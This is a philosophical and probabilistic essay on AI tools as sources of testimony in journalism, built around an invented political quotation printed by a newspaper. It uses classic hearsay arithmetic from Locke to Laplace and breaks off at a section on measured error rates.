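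Iizuka's own classification depends on the user, not the system. A user who takes an output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while one who uses it as a clue to form some other belief treats the source as an instrument. For example, when translating into Japanese, ChatGPT often rendered the philosophical term "defeat", which concerns the loss of justification, with a word for losing a contest. Someone who knows about this error can put in the right word and still save time. It is harder to treat people as instruments, because it is disrespectful to listen to someone only to draw conclusions from what they say, without expecting the truth, and nobody can ask a person the same question fifty times to learn their quirks. Users can repeat questions this way with a chatbot, and millions of them can share what they find.

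Under this classification, a reporter regards an AI tool as an instrument when using its quotation only to find the right minute of a recording, but can regard the same tool as a testifier by pasting the quotation into an article.

Taking an output at face value need not mean believing everything. Iizuka models a user who filters. If a tool's statements are true with probability *a*, and the user correctly sorts true statements from false ones with probability *b*, then the probability that a statement is true, given that the user believes it, is

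ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a tool is right 60% of the time and a user sorts its claims correctly 90% of the time, the formula gives about 93%, so a discerning user could get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre tool. Invented quotations are dangerous because they lower *b*. They tend to fit the speaker, so an editor who judges by whether the words sound like Poilievre may do no better than chance. In that case *b* is 0.5, and the formula gives 60%, the same as the tool's own accuracy.

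Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a chatbot to assert anything. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, since assertion is a social practice with norms. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, and one that developers have tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes their account of sanctions, which requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track, and a system with memory or further training could respond to their verdicts. But Butlin and Viebahn think that nothing is good or bad for a system without interests of its own, so a bad reputation harms the developer,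 which loses customers, but not the chatbot. Their conclusion would change if some AI system turned out to have interests, which measuring its accuracy could not settle. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously but also find the objections weighty.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025) bases an argument about evidence on the link between asserting a claim and answering for it. It starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting is an action by which a speaker takes on commitments. Someone who claims that an object is wholly copper commits herself to its conducting electricity, to its not being aluminium, and to defending the claim if challenged. She also commits herself to acting accordingly. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but does not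 grab a favourite toy and run, and so does not really grasp what the words mean.

If asserting something means taking responsibility for it, then only something that others can hold responsible can assert. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible. In their view, it makes sense to blame someone only if we can imagine them feeling remorse. We recognise remorse in faces and voices, and they question what it could mean for something that resembles a filing cabinet to feel it. They admit that this is controversial, but their argument needs only the conclusion about machines, which most writers on AI ethics accept for various reasons. On this view, machines cannot assert, and their outputs do not in themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do anything. A person can supply the missing responsibility by *vouching* for an output, which means taking responsibility for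 its accuracy. When nobody vouches, or the only people who might have done so had no way to check the output, there is a *testimony gap*. Some philosophers see a similar *responsibility gap* when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and nobody seems to be at fault.

Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before others use it. To show how much the person vouching contributes, they borrow Brandom's example of a parrot trained to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. A person who says this applies a concept and has to accept that the thing is coloured and not green, but the parrot accepts no such implications. Brandom compares the parrot to a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them, and Sparrow and Flenady say the same of AI outputs.

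Someone who vouched for an AI's claim and is later challenged might reply that the machine said so. Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from John McDowell, a colleague of Brandom's, between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for having made it. "The machine said so" is only an excuse. A person who says it is explaining why they made the claim and asking for leniency, but not supporting the claim. To justify it, they would have to give reasons for relying on the machine, such as its record of copying several hundred earlier speeches correctly.

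Sparrow and Flenady hold that a person can vouch for a machine's claim only if the community that will rely on it judges her suitably placed and qualified. She usually needs a way to tell whether the machine is working properly, but not a full explanation of how it works. It can be enough that her peers respect her judgement and she has watched the machine perform well over time. Professional membership and a good record both help. The gap never closes for good, because the community can change its mind, much as later judges can overturn a precedent in common law.

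This account mainly concerns people who vouch for a machine, such as its designer or a regulator. A reporter who prints a quotation vouches only for that quotation. If she has checked it against the video, she doesn't need to know whether the tool is reliable in general. An engineer who has tested the tool on thousands of speeches may be qualified to vouch for its overall accuracy but not for its output about a particular speech.

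### What the person adds

The claim that a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless someone vouches for it seems too strong. Suppose a hiker finds an old thermometer with no maker's name on it. She tests it in melting ice and boiling water, and checks it against the frost for a winter. If it proves accurate, she has good reason to believe its next reading, although nobody has vouched for it.

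Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the hiker has vouched for the claim herself. They write that a person may watch a machine's outputs, conclude that they track something and form beliefs on that basis, and that the person is then responsible for doing so. But if believing on good evidence already counts as vouching, then vouching isn't a further condition that evidence has to meet. Brandom also lets people infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is in front of it, because the two reliably go together, but he denies that the squawk can serve as a premise in the way a person's report can. That difference may not matter much to somebody who only wants to know whether the thing is red, but it matters when somebody disputes the claim.

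The testimony gap is better understood as a lack of anyone to answer for a claim than as a lack of evidence for it. When Claude Opus 5 quotes from a guideline it has in front of it, its measured record is evidence for the quotation, whether or not anyone answers for it. When a reporter copies a quotation without checking it, somebody answers for it, but the evidence is no better than before.

She therefore adds a great deal of evidence if she played the recording, but almost none if she only judged that the words sounded right. Either way, she gives readers somebody to complain to, and the risk to her reputation is indirect evidence for the claim. But if she doesn't mention the tool's role, she hides a reason to doubt the claim.

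It is less clear whether her vouching makes the words her own testimony. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a person who vouches for an output turns it into a judgement that she may have to defend. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* rejects this for text that people paste and publish as if they had written it. It argues that readers care about the thinking behind words, and that two identical texts can deserve different responses if only one came from somebody's thinking. It adds that people who haven't investigated a surprising claim in such text don't know enough to post it, and that those who have could write something better themselves.

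That argument is persuasive for essays and opinions, where readers want to know how the writer thinks and to ask questions afterwards. It is less persuasive for quotations, because a reader who wants to know what Poilievre said does not care how the reporter found the words, as long as she confirmed them. For claims of that kind, checking and vouching seem to be enough.

### Whether a reader can know what the reporter does not

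A reporter who merely repeats an AI tool's output may not know whether it is true. Whether her readers can know it depends on whether testimony can create knowledge or only pass it along. Many philosophers have found it obvious that testimony can only pass it along. Baggio states this principle in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*: if a hearer believes something solely because a speaker testified to it, and the hearer knows it, then the speaker knows it too.

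Jennifer Lackey's best-known argument against the principle is the case of Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Stella thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so after some research she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it. Lackey thinks the pupils do know it, because what Stella tells them is reliable even though her beliefs are not.

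In another of Lackey's examples, a woman called Bertha lies compulsively about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon alters her brain so that she also misperceives animals, in a pattern that exactly cancels out her lies. When she sees a deer, she thinks it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says it was a deer. Her hearers have no reason to doubt her, and they form true beliefs from a reliable source. If they can know from her report that there was a deer nearby, then a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says or being sincere. The example is bizarre, and some readers will feel that the hearers are merely lucky. Stella's case is more convincing because she deliberately consulted good sources.

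One can accept the Stella example and still defend a weaker principle, that only the first speaker in a chain must know the claim. Dummett holds this principle and, according to Baggio, so does Paul Faulkner. On this view, Stella's pupils can know about human evolution because biologists know about it and she is passing on their knowledge. The philosopher Joachim Horvath weakens the principle further, so that the first speaker only needs access to some source of knowledge other than testimony, such as having seen the thing, and then argues that even this version has a counterexample.

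AI is a harder case for the weaker principle than Stella is. Baggio imagines a woman describing her partner Tom's symptoms to HealthBot-X, a reliable medical AI, after five years without a diagnosis. HealthBot-X suggests a rare disorder, stiff-person syndrome, and recommends an antibody test that his doctors had not thought of. No human at the start of the chain knew what was wrong with Tom, so Baggio thinks that an AI system can start a chain of knowledge as well as continue one. Baggio's real example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures that biologists had not managed to work out.

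Baggio answers three objections. The first is that the AI is a mere conduit and the test result is the real source. Baggio replies that data need interpretation, and that nobody would have ordered the test without the AI. The second is that the doctors gain no knowledge from the AI. Baggio replies that they would gain it from a human colleague who used the same data in the same way, so it would be arbitrary to deny it here. The third is that the AI does not testify, since nobody can hold it responsible. Baggio replies that doctors can judge whether a heart consistently pumps blood as it should, even though nobody blames a heart, and that one can judge an AI system's accuracy similarly.

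These replies make it plausible that a hearer can learn something from a system that knows nothing. But anyone who compares the system to a heart also concedes what Sparrow and Flenady care about, because one cannot ask a heart to account for itself. Baggio also stipulates that HealthBot-X is good at diagnosis, and the doctors in the example had an antibody test that could confirm its suggestion. When a system supplies quotations from speeches, its reliability is in doubt. The reporter could have checked the quotations against the video, as the doctors could check the diagnosis with the test, but did not.

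Readers can therefore know something that the reporter relaying it does not, as long as something earlier in the chain reliably ties the words to the facts. If the tool in the Times case had been excellent and had copied Poilievre's actual words from an official transcript, the reporter would still have lacked knowledge, because she had good reason to check such output and did not. Her readers had no such reason, so on Lackey's account they could have known what Poilievre said. In a similar case of Lackey's, a woman ignores misleading medical evidence that her eyesight is unreliable, correctly reports seeing a badger, and gives a friend knowledge that she lacks herself. It is uncomfortable that readers could be better placed than the journalist, but this would be only because they had not been told about the reason to check.

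A false premise doesn't always prevent knowledge either. Baggio discusses a man who reads 2:58 p.m. on his watch and concludes that he is not late for a meeting at seven. The time is really 2:57, but he surely knows that he isn't late. If he learned of the error, he could still rely on the belief that it was about 2:58, which the same look at the watch supports. In another case, someone sees a classmate, Nogot, driving a Ford that Nogot claims to own, and concludes that somebody in the class owns one. Nogot does not own it, but the conclusion is true because another classmate happens to own a Ford. It was never knowledge, because nothing would be left to support it if the error came to light.

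A reader who concluded from the invented quotation that Poilievre objected to the defections was right, but is more like the observer of Nogot than like the man with the watch. Without the quotation, the reader has no approximately correct version of it to rely on, only the general expectation that party leaders dislike losing members.

### The reporter as mediator

Most work on testimony considers a speaker and a hearer. Claveau and Turbide's *Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others* adds an intermediary, the *mediator*, that supplies informational cues along with the speaker's claim. Journalists, social media and search engines are all mediators. In a newspaper, the cues include the speaker's name, the date and the quotation marks, which mark the speaker's exact words.

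The Times reporter claimed that Poilievre had said certain words in March, and those words appeared to be his demand that the defectors resign at once. A mediator such as a reporter normally answers for the claim that the words were said, and the speaker answers for the demand. If Poilievre had really said the words, readers who thought the demand unfair could have complained to him. Because he had not, the article made him answerable for a demand that nobody had made. Sparrow and Flenady worry that AI will lead people to hold individuals responsible for claims they never asserted. They have in mind people who must vouch for machines they can't check, but the worry applies even more clearly to a misquoted politician, who did not choose to use the tool.

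Claveau and Turbide name two principles that are key to current debates over social media, *transparent relevance* and *measured gatekeeping*. Both apply fairly naturally to newspapers. Transparency would plausibly include telling readers how the newspaper got a quotation whenever that affects how far they should believe it. Gatekeeping would plausibly mean keeping out words that nobody has confirmed, but "measured" suggests that a newspaper shouldn't refuse everything a machine has handled, since a search tool that only finds recordings does readers no harm.

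An AI tool that summarises speeches also functions as a mediator. The one between Poilievre and the reporter displayed cues that were wrong. The difference between the two mediators appears only when somebody objects.

### Passing a challenge back

Someone who repeats a newspaper story at dinner and is asked how she knows it can properly answer that it was in the Times. Brandom, Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler have all argued, in somewhat different ways, that this is distinctive of testimony. A speaker who asserts something takes on the job of defending it, and hearers who believe it on her word may refer challengers to her, whereas someone who works it out for herself has nobody to refer them to.

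"It was in the Times" sounds a lot like "the machine said so", but the newspaper can answer a challenge. It can say who heard the quoted speech and where the recording is, or print a correction. When a claim has passed through a chain of people, asking each one for their source eventually leads to someone who was there or someone who has to admit that they have no grounds. If the reporter had got the quotation from a freelancer in Ottawa, she could have asked the freelancer for her notes.

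An AI tool breaks this sequence. If the reporter had typed a follow-up question, the tool would have produced another output, perhaps an apology or a confident repetition, which would also have needed checking. Some tools keep a useful record of the pages they searched, but a person has to read it and decide what it proves. So the last person who accepted the words has to answer the challenge. Sparrow and Flenady make this point when they write that the voucher's duties "cannot be discharged" by pointing to the machine.

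The tool had also given the reporter a link, though. If she had followed it and found the sentence, she could have told Iris which speech it came from and at what minute, and Iris could have checked for herself. Any challenge would then have been to the recording of Poilievre rather than to the reporter, and the tool would no longer have mattered, much as a library catalogue doesn't once the reader has the book. AI output leaves a challenger with no further source to check only when nobody has traced it to a person or a record.

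*LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a further reason for wanting claims that people can trace back to their source. Suppose David thinks a group should shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one accuser, not two, and he can find that out only by asking Carol and Bob for their sources. According to the essay, claims without sources give the appearance of a consensus that may not exist.

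The right to pass a challenge back is also worth little if nobody receives it. Iris waited more than two weeks for an answer.

### Dividing the responsibility

Philosophers who write about learning machines usually make responsibility depend on control and foresight. Löhr describes the worry that it is hard to blame a person for an event she neither controlled nor could have predicted. The parties in the chain from an AI tool to a newspaper's readers differ considerably in how much control and foresight they have.

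Many philosophers hold that the people or companies responsible for a chatbot speak through it. Löhr finds this *proxy* view in work by Philip Nickel and by Green and Michel, and accepts it for simple commands. A customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is dealing with Amazon, which owes an apology if socks arrive. But a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home might wrongly report that the sun is shining. Amazon might be responsible for selling a defective product, but it would not have chosen that statement and could not have predicted it. Löhr thinks that assertions and promises normally create obligations to particular hearers, and that here nobody seems to have that obligation. The choice is then between denying that chatbots speak and widening the concept of responsibility to include them, and Löhr prefers the second.

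Widening the concept of responsibility to include chatbots would not do much for Poilievre, because a chatbot would still have nothing to lose and no way to correct the record in the newspaper. Löhr's examples are also private conversations, in which there is no further person to ask, whereas someone who prints a chatbot's output can be asked about it.

The developer is still responsible for how often its tool makes errors and for the form in which they reach users, but much less so for any particular sentence. It can foresee that the tool will invent some quotations, though not which ones. It also controls whether a generated summary appears between quotation marks and whether the tool checks a quotation against a transcript before displaying it. Freiman notes that chatbots present their answers as if a person were typing them, which is also a design choice.

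The Poilievre case has no testimony gap in the strict sense, because the reporter who vouched for the quotation had nearly full control over that sentence and was well placed to check it, but did not. A real gap would open if a publisher had reporters put their names to dozens of machine-written summaries a day, from sources they had no time to open. Sparrow and Flenady see a problem of justice when people want to rely on a machine and simply hold someone responsible who could not have verified its output. In such a newsroom, a rule that reporters are responsible for everything under their bylines would protect the publisher more than the reader.

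The editors' responsibility falls somewhere in between. It would be harsh to blame them for not recognising an invention that read well, but they could easily have asked where the words came from. If the reporter had said she got them from an AI tool, the editors would have had the same reason to doubt them as she did. If she had concealed it, she would have been almost entirely responsible.

The publisher has the most control over everything except the sentence itself, since it writes the rules, buys the tools, sets the deadlines and decides who reads complaints. Freiman borrows the problem of *many hands* from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The problem arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to be to blame. Freiman is confident that the people and institutions behind AI-testimony are responsible for it, but leaves the question of how to divide that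 responsibility among them for later work. Palermos (2025), in *Knowledge from AI*, approaches the same problem through John Greco's idea of massively shared agency.

Holding the developer more responsible may not make the reporter less responsible. She is just as responsible for skipping the video even though the developer built a tool that puts summaries in quotation marks. Each party answers for what it controlled, and several can be fully responsible for different failures that led to the same false sentence.

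In this account, readers are mostly the people the others owe something to. A false quotation wrongs them as well as the person quoted, and Löhr's point that assertions create obligations to particular hearers explains why Iris was entitled to an answer. But a reader who posts the quotation becomes a mediator too. If she writes "according to the Times," she tells her own readers where to take a challenge. She did nothing wrong if she posted it in April, but if she saw the correction in May, she owed the people who had read her post a correction, just as the newspaper had owed her one.

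## How probability changes along a chain

How strongly a reader should believe a claim depends on how often each party in the chain correctly passes on what it received, and on what kinds of mistakes each party makes. Philosophers and mathematicians were already arguing about this in the seventeenth century, mostly with the Gospels in mind, and they worked out most of the arithmetic needed for a chain that includes an AI tool.

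### Hearsay from Locke to Hume

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke applied a rule of English law to belief in general. Courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the people who vouched for it. Locke reasoned that a credible man's first-hand account is good evidence, a second man's repetition of it is weaker, and a third man's repetition of the second is weaker again. He complained that many people instead trusted an opinion more the longer others had repeated it. Repetition cannot help, he argued, because "no probability can rise higher than its first original". He thought anyone who had compared writers' citations with the originals knew how little a quotation deserved belief when the original was missing, and that a quotation of a quotation deserved even less.

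In 1699 two churchmen calculated how quickly a story loses credibility as it is passed on. One was John Craig, in *Theologiae Christianae Principia Mathematica*. He measured a story's strength by the number of eyewitnesses it was worth. Each retelling removed a tenth of one eyewitness's worth, and the passage of time removed a further amount that grew with the square of the years elapsed. He calculated that the story of Christ, starting with four Gospel writers, would have lost all credibility after about 800 years if people had passed it on only by word of mouth. Craig counted a written account as worth ten spoken ones and deducted much less for copying than for retelling, so the written story would last 3,150 years. He concluded that Christ must return before then, within 1,454 years of 1696.

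Craig chose these values himself, without data. His "probability" is an amount of evidence, not a number between 0 and 1, as the blogger benarmus explains in *Forecasting the Second Coming*. The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler reads it as something like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, a scale on which evidence from separate witnesses can be added. Even on that reading, subtracting a fixed amount for each retelling is wrong, because the amount of evidence lost at each link depends on how strong the evidence was when it arrived.

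The other churchman, George Hooper, wrote *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, which the Royal Society published without his name. Hooper multiplied, whereas Craig subtracted. If a reporter who gives five sixths of certainty brings news of a gift of £1,200, the news is worth a sure £1,000. If that reporter heard it from somebody equally credible, it is worth five sixths of that. Hooper compared this loss to interest. If each reporter gives 100/106 of certainty, every retelling reduces the value of the news as much as a year's delay would at 6% interest, and after twelve retellings the report is as likely to be false as true. If each gives 1,000/1,001, it takes 695 retellings to reach that point.

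In *Of unphilosophical probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume discussed a problem for ancient history. Reports of Julius Caesar have passed through so many mouths and copies that, if each step weakened them, hardly any evidence should be left, yet nobody expects posterity to doubt that Caesar lived. Hume answered that the copying steps are all of one kind and all depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists. "After we know one, we know all of them," he wrote. He was mainly explaining how a belief keeps its force in the mind, and he conceded that if every link were merely probable, any history would eventually lose all its evidence. Hooper's figures still largely support Hume, because a report that takes 695 steps to fall to an even bet loses too little over a dozen steps to matter in practice.

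Hume's point applies to the Poilievre quotation. There is no sign that the reporter, the editors or the printers altered the sentence about turncoats after the tool displayed it, or that people who copied it from the newspaper did. The error came from a single step, when the tool appeared to copy a quotation but made it up. The number of links in a chain is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it.

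William Roche and Tomoji Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove a version of Locke's rule without assuming particular numbers. Suppose Jones says that Smith said that a miracle occurred. Jones's word is evidence about what Smith said, and through that about the miracle. Suppose also that Jones's word would add no evidence about the miracle for someone who already knew whether Smith had said it. Then Jones's report must support the claim that a miracle occurred less than it supports the claim that Smith said so. They show that this holds on all thirteen of the main measures of support in the literature, though the loss may be slight.

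Their condition fails if a person in the chain has a source of her own. A reporter who has listened to the recording gives readers evidence about the speech beyond the tool's output, so her report can raise the probability that the quotation is genuine.

### Two links and more

Suppose an AI tool correctly answers 90% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a minister attended a meeting, and a reporter passes on its answers correctly 95% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, as are the later ones for tools, journalists and newspapers. The printed answer is right when neither the tool nor the reporter makes a mistake, which happens in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. It is also right when the tool is wrong and the reporter accidentally reverses its answer, which happens in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. So the printed answer is right 86% of the time.

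A link that is right with probability *p* is better than a coin toss by an amount that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 2p − 1. For the tool this is 0.8 and for the reporter 0.9. Along the chain these amounts multiply, which gives 0.72, and half of that added to one half gives 86% again. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), gives the rule for any number of links:

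P = ½ + ½ (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) … (2pᵣ − 1)

A second relay at 95% lowers the probability to 82%, and ten such relays after the tool lower it to 64%. As the chain grows, the probability approaches 50% but never drops below it, as long as each link does better than chance. If any link guesses at random, its factor is zero, and the probability stays at 50% however carefully later links copy the claim.

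Hooper's method of multiplying the probabilities would give 85.5% for the two links, because it ignores errors that cancel out. Laplace shows that multiplying is correct when there are infinitely many possible answers. A quotation has countless possible wordings, so a reporter who garbles a false one will almost never restore the speaker's real words by accident. With *n* equally likely answers, the probability after a long chain falls towards 1/n, the probability that the answer had before anyone reported it.

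The 86% figure depends on assumptions that fail in real chains. It assumes that errors at the two links are unrelated, but a muffled recording can mislead both the software and the person. It also assumes that each link turns yes into no as often as no into yes, but some tools affirm whatever the question suggests. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. A tool that is 99% accurate on four fifths of its tasks and 54% accurate on the rest averages 90%, and a reporter who does not know which kind of task she has given it learns little from the average.

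The reader should be 86% confident only if the claim was as likely to be true as false before she received the report. The report is about six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (86 to 14), and she has to combine this likelihood ratio with whatever else she knows. If only one in ten such claims is true, the same report should leave her about 41% confident.

### What a wrong report would look like

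The chapter on testimony in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, in Project Gutenberg's edition, shows that two reports from the same witness can deserve very different degrees of belief. An urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets. Someone draws one, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. There are two ways this could have come about:

1. Number 79 came out, which has a probability of 1/1,000, and the witness told the truth, which has a probability of 9/10. Together these give 9/10,000.
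2. Another number came out (999/1,000), the witness lied (1/10), and of the 999 numbers that had not come out he happened to pick 79 (1/999). Together these give 1/10,000.

The announcement is nine times as likely to be true as false, so it is rational to believe it with 90% confidence, even though the chance of 79 was tiny beforehand.

Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces that the white one was drawn. The probability that the white ball was drawn and the witness told the truth is still 9/10,000. But a lying witness no longer has 999 false announcements to choose from, because when a black ball is drawn the only lie is "white". The probability that a black ball was drawn and the witness lied is therefore 999/10,000. Given the announcement, the probability that the ball was white is 9/1,008, which is under 1%.

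Laplace also considers a witness who has an interest in announcing number 79 and names it in one of every nine lies. The probability that his announcement of 79 is true then falls from 90% to 7.5%. Laplace notes that the same interest might make him more truthful when 79 is drawn, but this can raise the probability only to about 8%.

All these cases follow one formula. Let π be the probability of the claim before the report, *a* the accuracy of the source, and *h* the chance that the source's error, when it makes one, takes the form of this very claim. The probability that the claim is true is then

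πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a)h)

*h* is 1/999 for the scattered lies, 1/9 for the interested witness, and 1 for the white ball. A reader therefore needs to know both how accurate a source is and where its errors tend to fall.

AI tools make all these kinds of errors. A model that guesses somebody's birthday has 364 wrong dates to choose from, which makes it like the witness with the tickets. A tool used to find something rare is like the witness to the white ball. Suppose a reporter asks a tool which of 1,000 speeches contain a certain slur, and only one does. If the tool judges each speech correctly 90% of the time, it will wrongly flag about 100 speeches, and will probably also flag the one that contains the slur.

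Invented quotations come closest to the lies of Laplace's interested witness, although the tool need not have an interest in anything. Errors that favour expected remarks affect the probability in the same way as lies that serve the witness's interests. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance that a party leader would make a certain remark in a given speech, and a 90% accurate tool reports that he made it. If one in every 100 quotations the tool invents for him would be that remark, the report is 47% likely to be true. If one in every 10,000 would be, it is 99% likely to be true.

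An intermediate case is a tool that invents remarks in the same proportions as the leader really makes them. The plausibility of a remark then raises π and *h* equally and almost cancels out, so the report is about 90% likely to be true whether the remark is typical of him or surprising. A quotation that sounds like the speaker therefore deserves no more trust than the tool's other output, unless the tool's inventions sound less like him than his own speeches do. The opposite is more likely, because models generate probable text, while politicians digress and joke about the local football team. In that case a perfectly typical quotation deserves less belief than the tool's average output, and the calls for defectors to resign would have been an example.

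The strength of this effect depends on *h*, which varies with the tool, the speaker and the request, and which a reader cannot observe. Laplace admits in *De la probabilité des témoignages* that mistakes are not spread evenly among the tickets when some look more like the drawn one than others, and that it would be very hard to express this in a formula.

### The journalist as a filter

In the two-link chain, the reporter could only preserve or reduce the tool's accuracy. Reporters also discard items, which can raise the share that are true. Suppose a tool supplies 1,000 items, of which 900 are true. The reporter wrongly drops 5% of the true ones and prints the other 855. If she catches 80% of the 100 false ones, she prints 20 of them, and 97.7% of her 875 printed items are true. If she catches only 20%, she prints 80 false items, and the share falls to 91.4%.

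When a reporter filters a tool's output, the odds that a printed item is true are multiplied by the share of true items she passes divided by the share of false ones she passes. The careful reporter passes 95% of the true items and 20% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by 4.75, from 9 to 1 to nearly 43 to 1. The careless reporter multiplies them by less than 1.2. A reporter who passed 95% of the true items but caught only 5% of the false ones would drop both at the same rate, so her printed items would be exactly as accurate as the tool's output. Iizuka's formula for a discerning user covers the special case in which a person is equally good at recognising truths and errors, but journalists may not be. For example, someone who cuts whatever looks odd may lose many true items and still keep the invented quotations.

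The catch rate depends mostly on how the reporter checks. Playing the recording exposes nearly every false quotation, while reading the words for plausibility exposes mainly the absurd ones. The model also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, which can make its results too optimistic when a tool improves. Suppose a better version of the tool is right 95% of the time, leaving 50 false items in 1,000. If the careful reporter still caught 80% of them, 98.9% of her printed items would be true. But if the 50 errors the tool no longer makes were absurd ones that she would have caught anyway, she would miss the same 20 as before, and 97.8% of her printed items would be true, barely more than the earlier 97.7%. If the improvement also led her to check less, so that she caught only 20% of the remaining errors, she would print 40 of them. The share of true items would then fall to 95.8%, lower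 than before the tool improved, even though the tool made half as many errors.

### A reader who does not know whether anyone used AI

Readers seldom know which of these processes lies behind an article. Suppose that a newspaper's ordinary items are right 98% of the time, and that items taken unchecked from AI are right 86% of the time, like the reports from the two-link chain. If *u* is the chance that a given item is of the unchecked kind, the reader's confidence in it should be

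0.98(1 − u) + 0.86u = 0.98 − 0.12u

This comes to about 97% when *u* is 9% and 92% when *u* is 50%. If *u* rises from 9% to 50%, the reader should therefore expect 80 wrong items in every thousand instead of 31.

The formula applies only to AI output that nobody has checked. An AI-generated item that has passed the careful reporter's checks is 97.7% likely to be true, slightly less than an ordinary item, so learning that a newspaper with good checking has started to use AI should hardly affect a reader's confidence. A disclosure or a detector can show at most that somebody used AI, not whether anyone checked the result. The reader has to guess that from what she knows about the publisher.

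A published mistake is better evidence. Of 10,000 items at a newspaper where *u* is 9%, 900 come unchecked from AI, and 126 of these are wrong. Of the other 9,100, 182 are wrong. That makes 308 wrong items, so a reader who learns only that an item was false should raise her estimate that it came unchecked from AI from 9% to 126 out of 308, or 41%. If reporters have steady habits, the same estimate applies to that reporter's next item, and confidence in it falls to 93%. One exposed error among hundreds of accurate quotations can therefore matter more than a simple count of successes and failures suggests, because it is also evidence about how the reporter works. This depends on the habit continuing, and a reporter may well change hers after a public correction.

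### Two newspapers and one tool

A reader might check a claim by looking for it in a second newspaper. Suppose the claim had a 50% chance of being true before either report, and each newspaper is nine times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If the newspapers reached the claim independently, the two ratios multiply to give odds of 81 to 1, so the claim is 98.8% likely to be true. If both took it from the same AI answer, the second report adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 90%. The reader can't tell which case applies just from seeing two articles.

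Separate reporters add a little support even when they share a tool, because one may copy its answer correctly when the other makes a mistake. Suppose that each of two reporters relays with 95% accuracy from a tool that is 90% accurate. Either report alone deserves 86% belief. Two agreeing reports deserve 97.4% if they rest on separate tools, but only 89.8% if they rest on one answer from one tool. More agreeing reports of that same answer would bring the figure closer to 90% but never past it, in line with Locke's rule about the first original.

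Most readers cannot tell whether two newspapers share a source. If there is a one in five chance that the second newspaper took its information from the first, the probability that the claim they agree on is false rises from 1.2% to 3.3%. Using two AI tools does not guarantee independence either, since developers train them on much of the same text and they may make the same mistake.

A word-for-word match between two newspapers can be excellent evidence for a quotation or none at all, depending on where each newspaper got the words. In Laplace's essay, two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both announce that number 2 has come out of an urn. If the urn held two numbers, the chance that they are right is 21 in 22. If it held a hundred, the chance is 2,079 in 2,080, because liars who had not consulted each other would hardly ever pick the same number.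 Laplace assumes that the witnesses have no secret agreement, so his reasoning makes a matching quotation practically certain only if the newspapers got it independently. Two newspapers that copied the same invention would also print identical words.

The same goes for asking one tool twice. The model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday made scattered errors, so its inconsistent answers showed that it was unreliable. A tool whose errors tend towards the expected answer may give the same made-up answer every time.

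Hooper's essay shows how easily people overrate agreement. He supposed that ten separate lines of oral tradition had each decayed until its story was as likely to be false as true, and calculated that if all ten agreed, the odds in favour of the story would be over a thousand to one. For a yes-or-no claim this cannot be right. A source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and by Laplace's formula, agreement among ten such sources leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

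Two reports can also count against each other when neither looks doubtful alone. Laplace mentions a witness who saw a man dead a fortnight ago and another who saw the same man alive yesterday. The reports can hardly both be true, so at least one witness deserves much less belief than he would on his own. A reader can compare reports this way without access to anyone's sources. This is useful for AI summaries that combine details from several documents, where each detail may look ordinary and only the combination is incredible.

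### The order of the links

When every link is equally likely to err in either direction, the order of the links makes no difference, because the factors in Laplace's formula can be multiplied in any order. Real links often err more in one direction than the other. An AI tool may add remarks that nobody made, while an editor short of space removes remarks at random.

Suppose a speaker made 100 remarks and might have made 100 others. The tool keeps every real remark it receives and adds 30% of whichever of the 200 are missing, and the editor cuts half of whatever arrives. If the tool works first, it passes on 100 real remarks and 30 invented ones. The editor leaves 50 and 15, so 77% of the published remarks are real. If the editor works first, 50 real remarks reach the tool, which restores 15 real ones and adds 30 invented ones. Now 65 of the 95 published remarks are real, or 68%. The share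 is lower in the second order because nobody cuts what the tool adds.

The difference is much larger when the editor checks remarks against a recording than when the editor cuts them at random. Checking the reporter's notes cannot remove an error that a tool introduces later, when it shortens the article or writes the headline. A check made after the tool has finished can remove it, if the checker has the recording and not just the text.

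## Measurements of AI in the news: how accurate, how common, how often disclosed

Laplace could assume how truthful his witnesses were, but applying his formulas to a real news article requires measuring how often AI tools misreport their sources, how often their output is published, and how many of their errors journalists catch beforehand. Researchers have counted errors and AI-written articles on a large scale, but they know very little about how many errors journalists catch.

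### The broadcasters' audit of AI assistants

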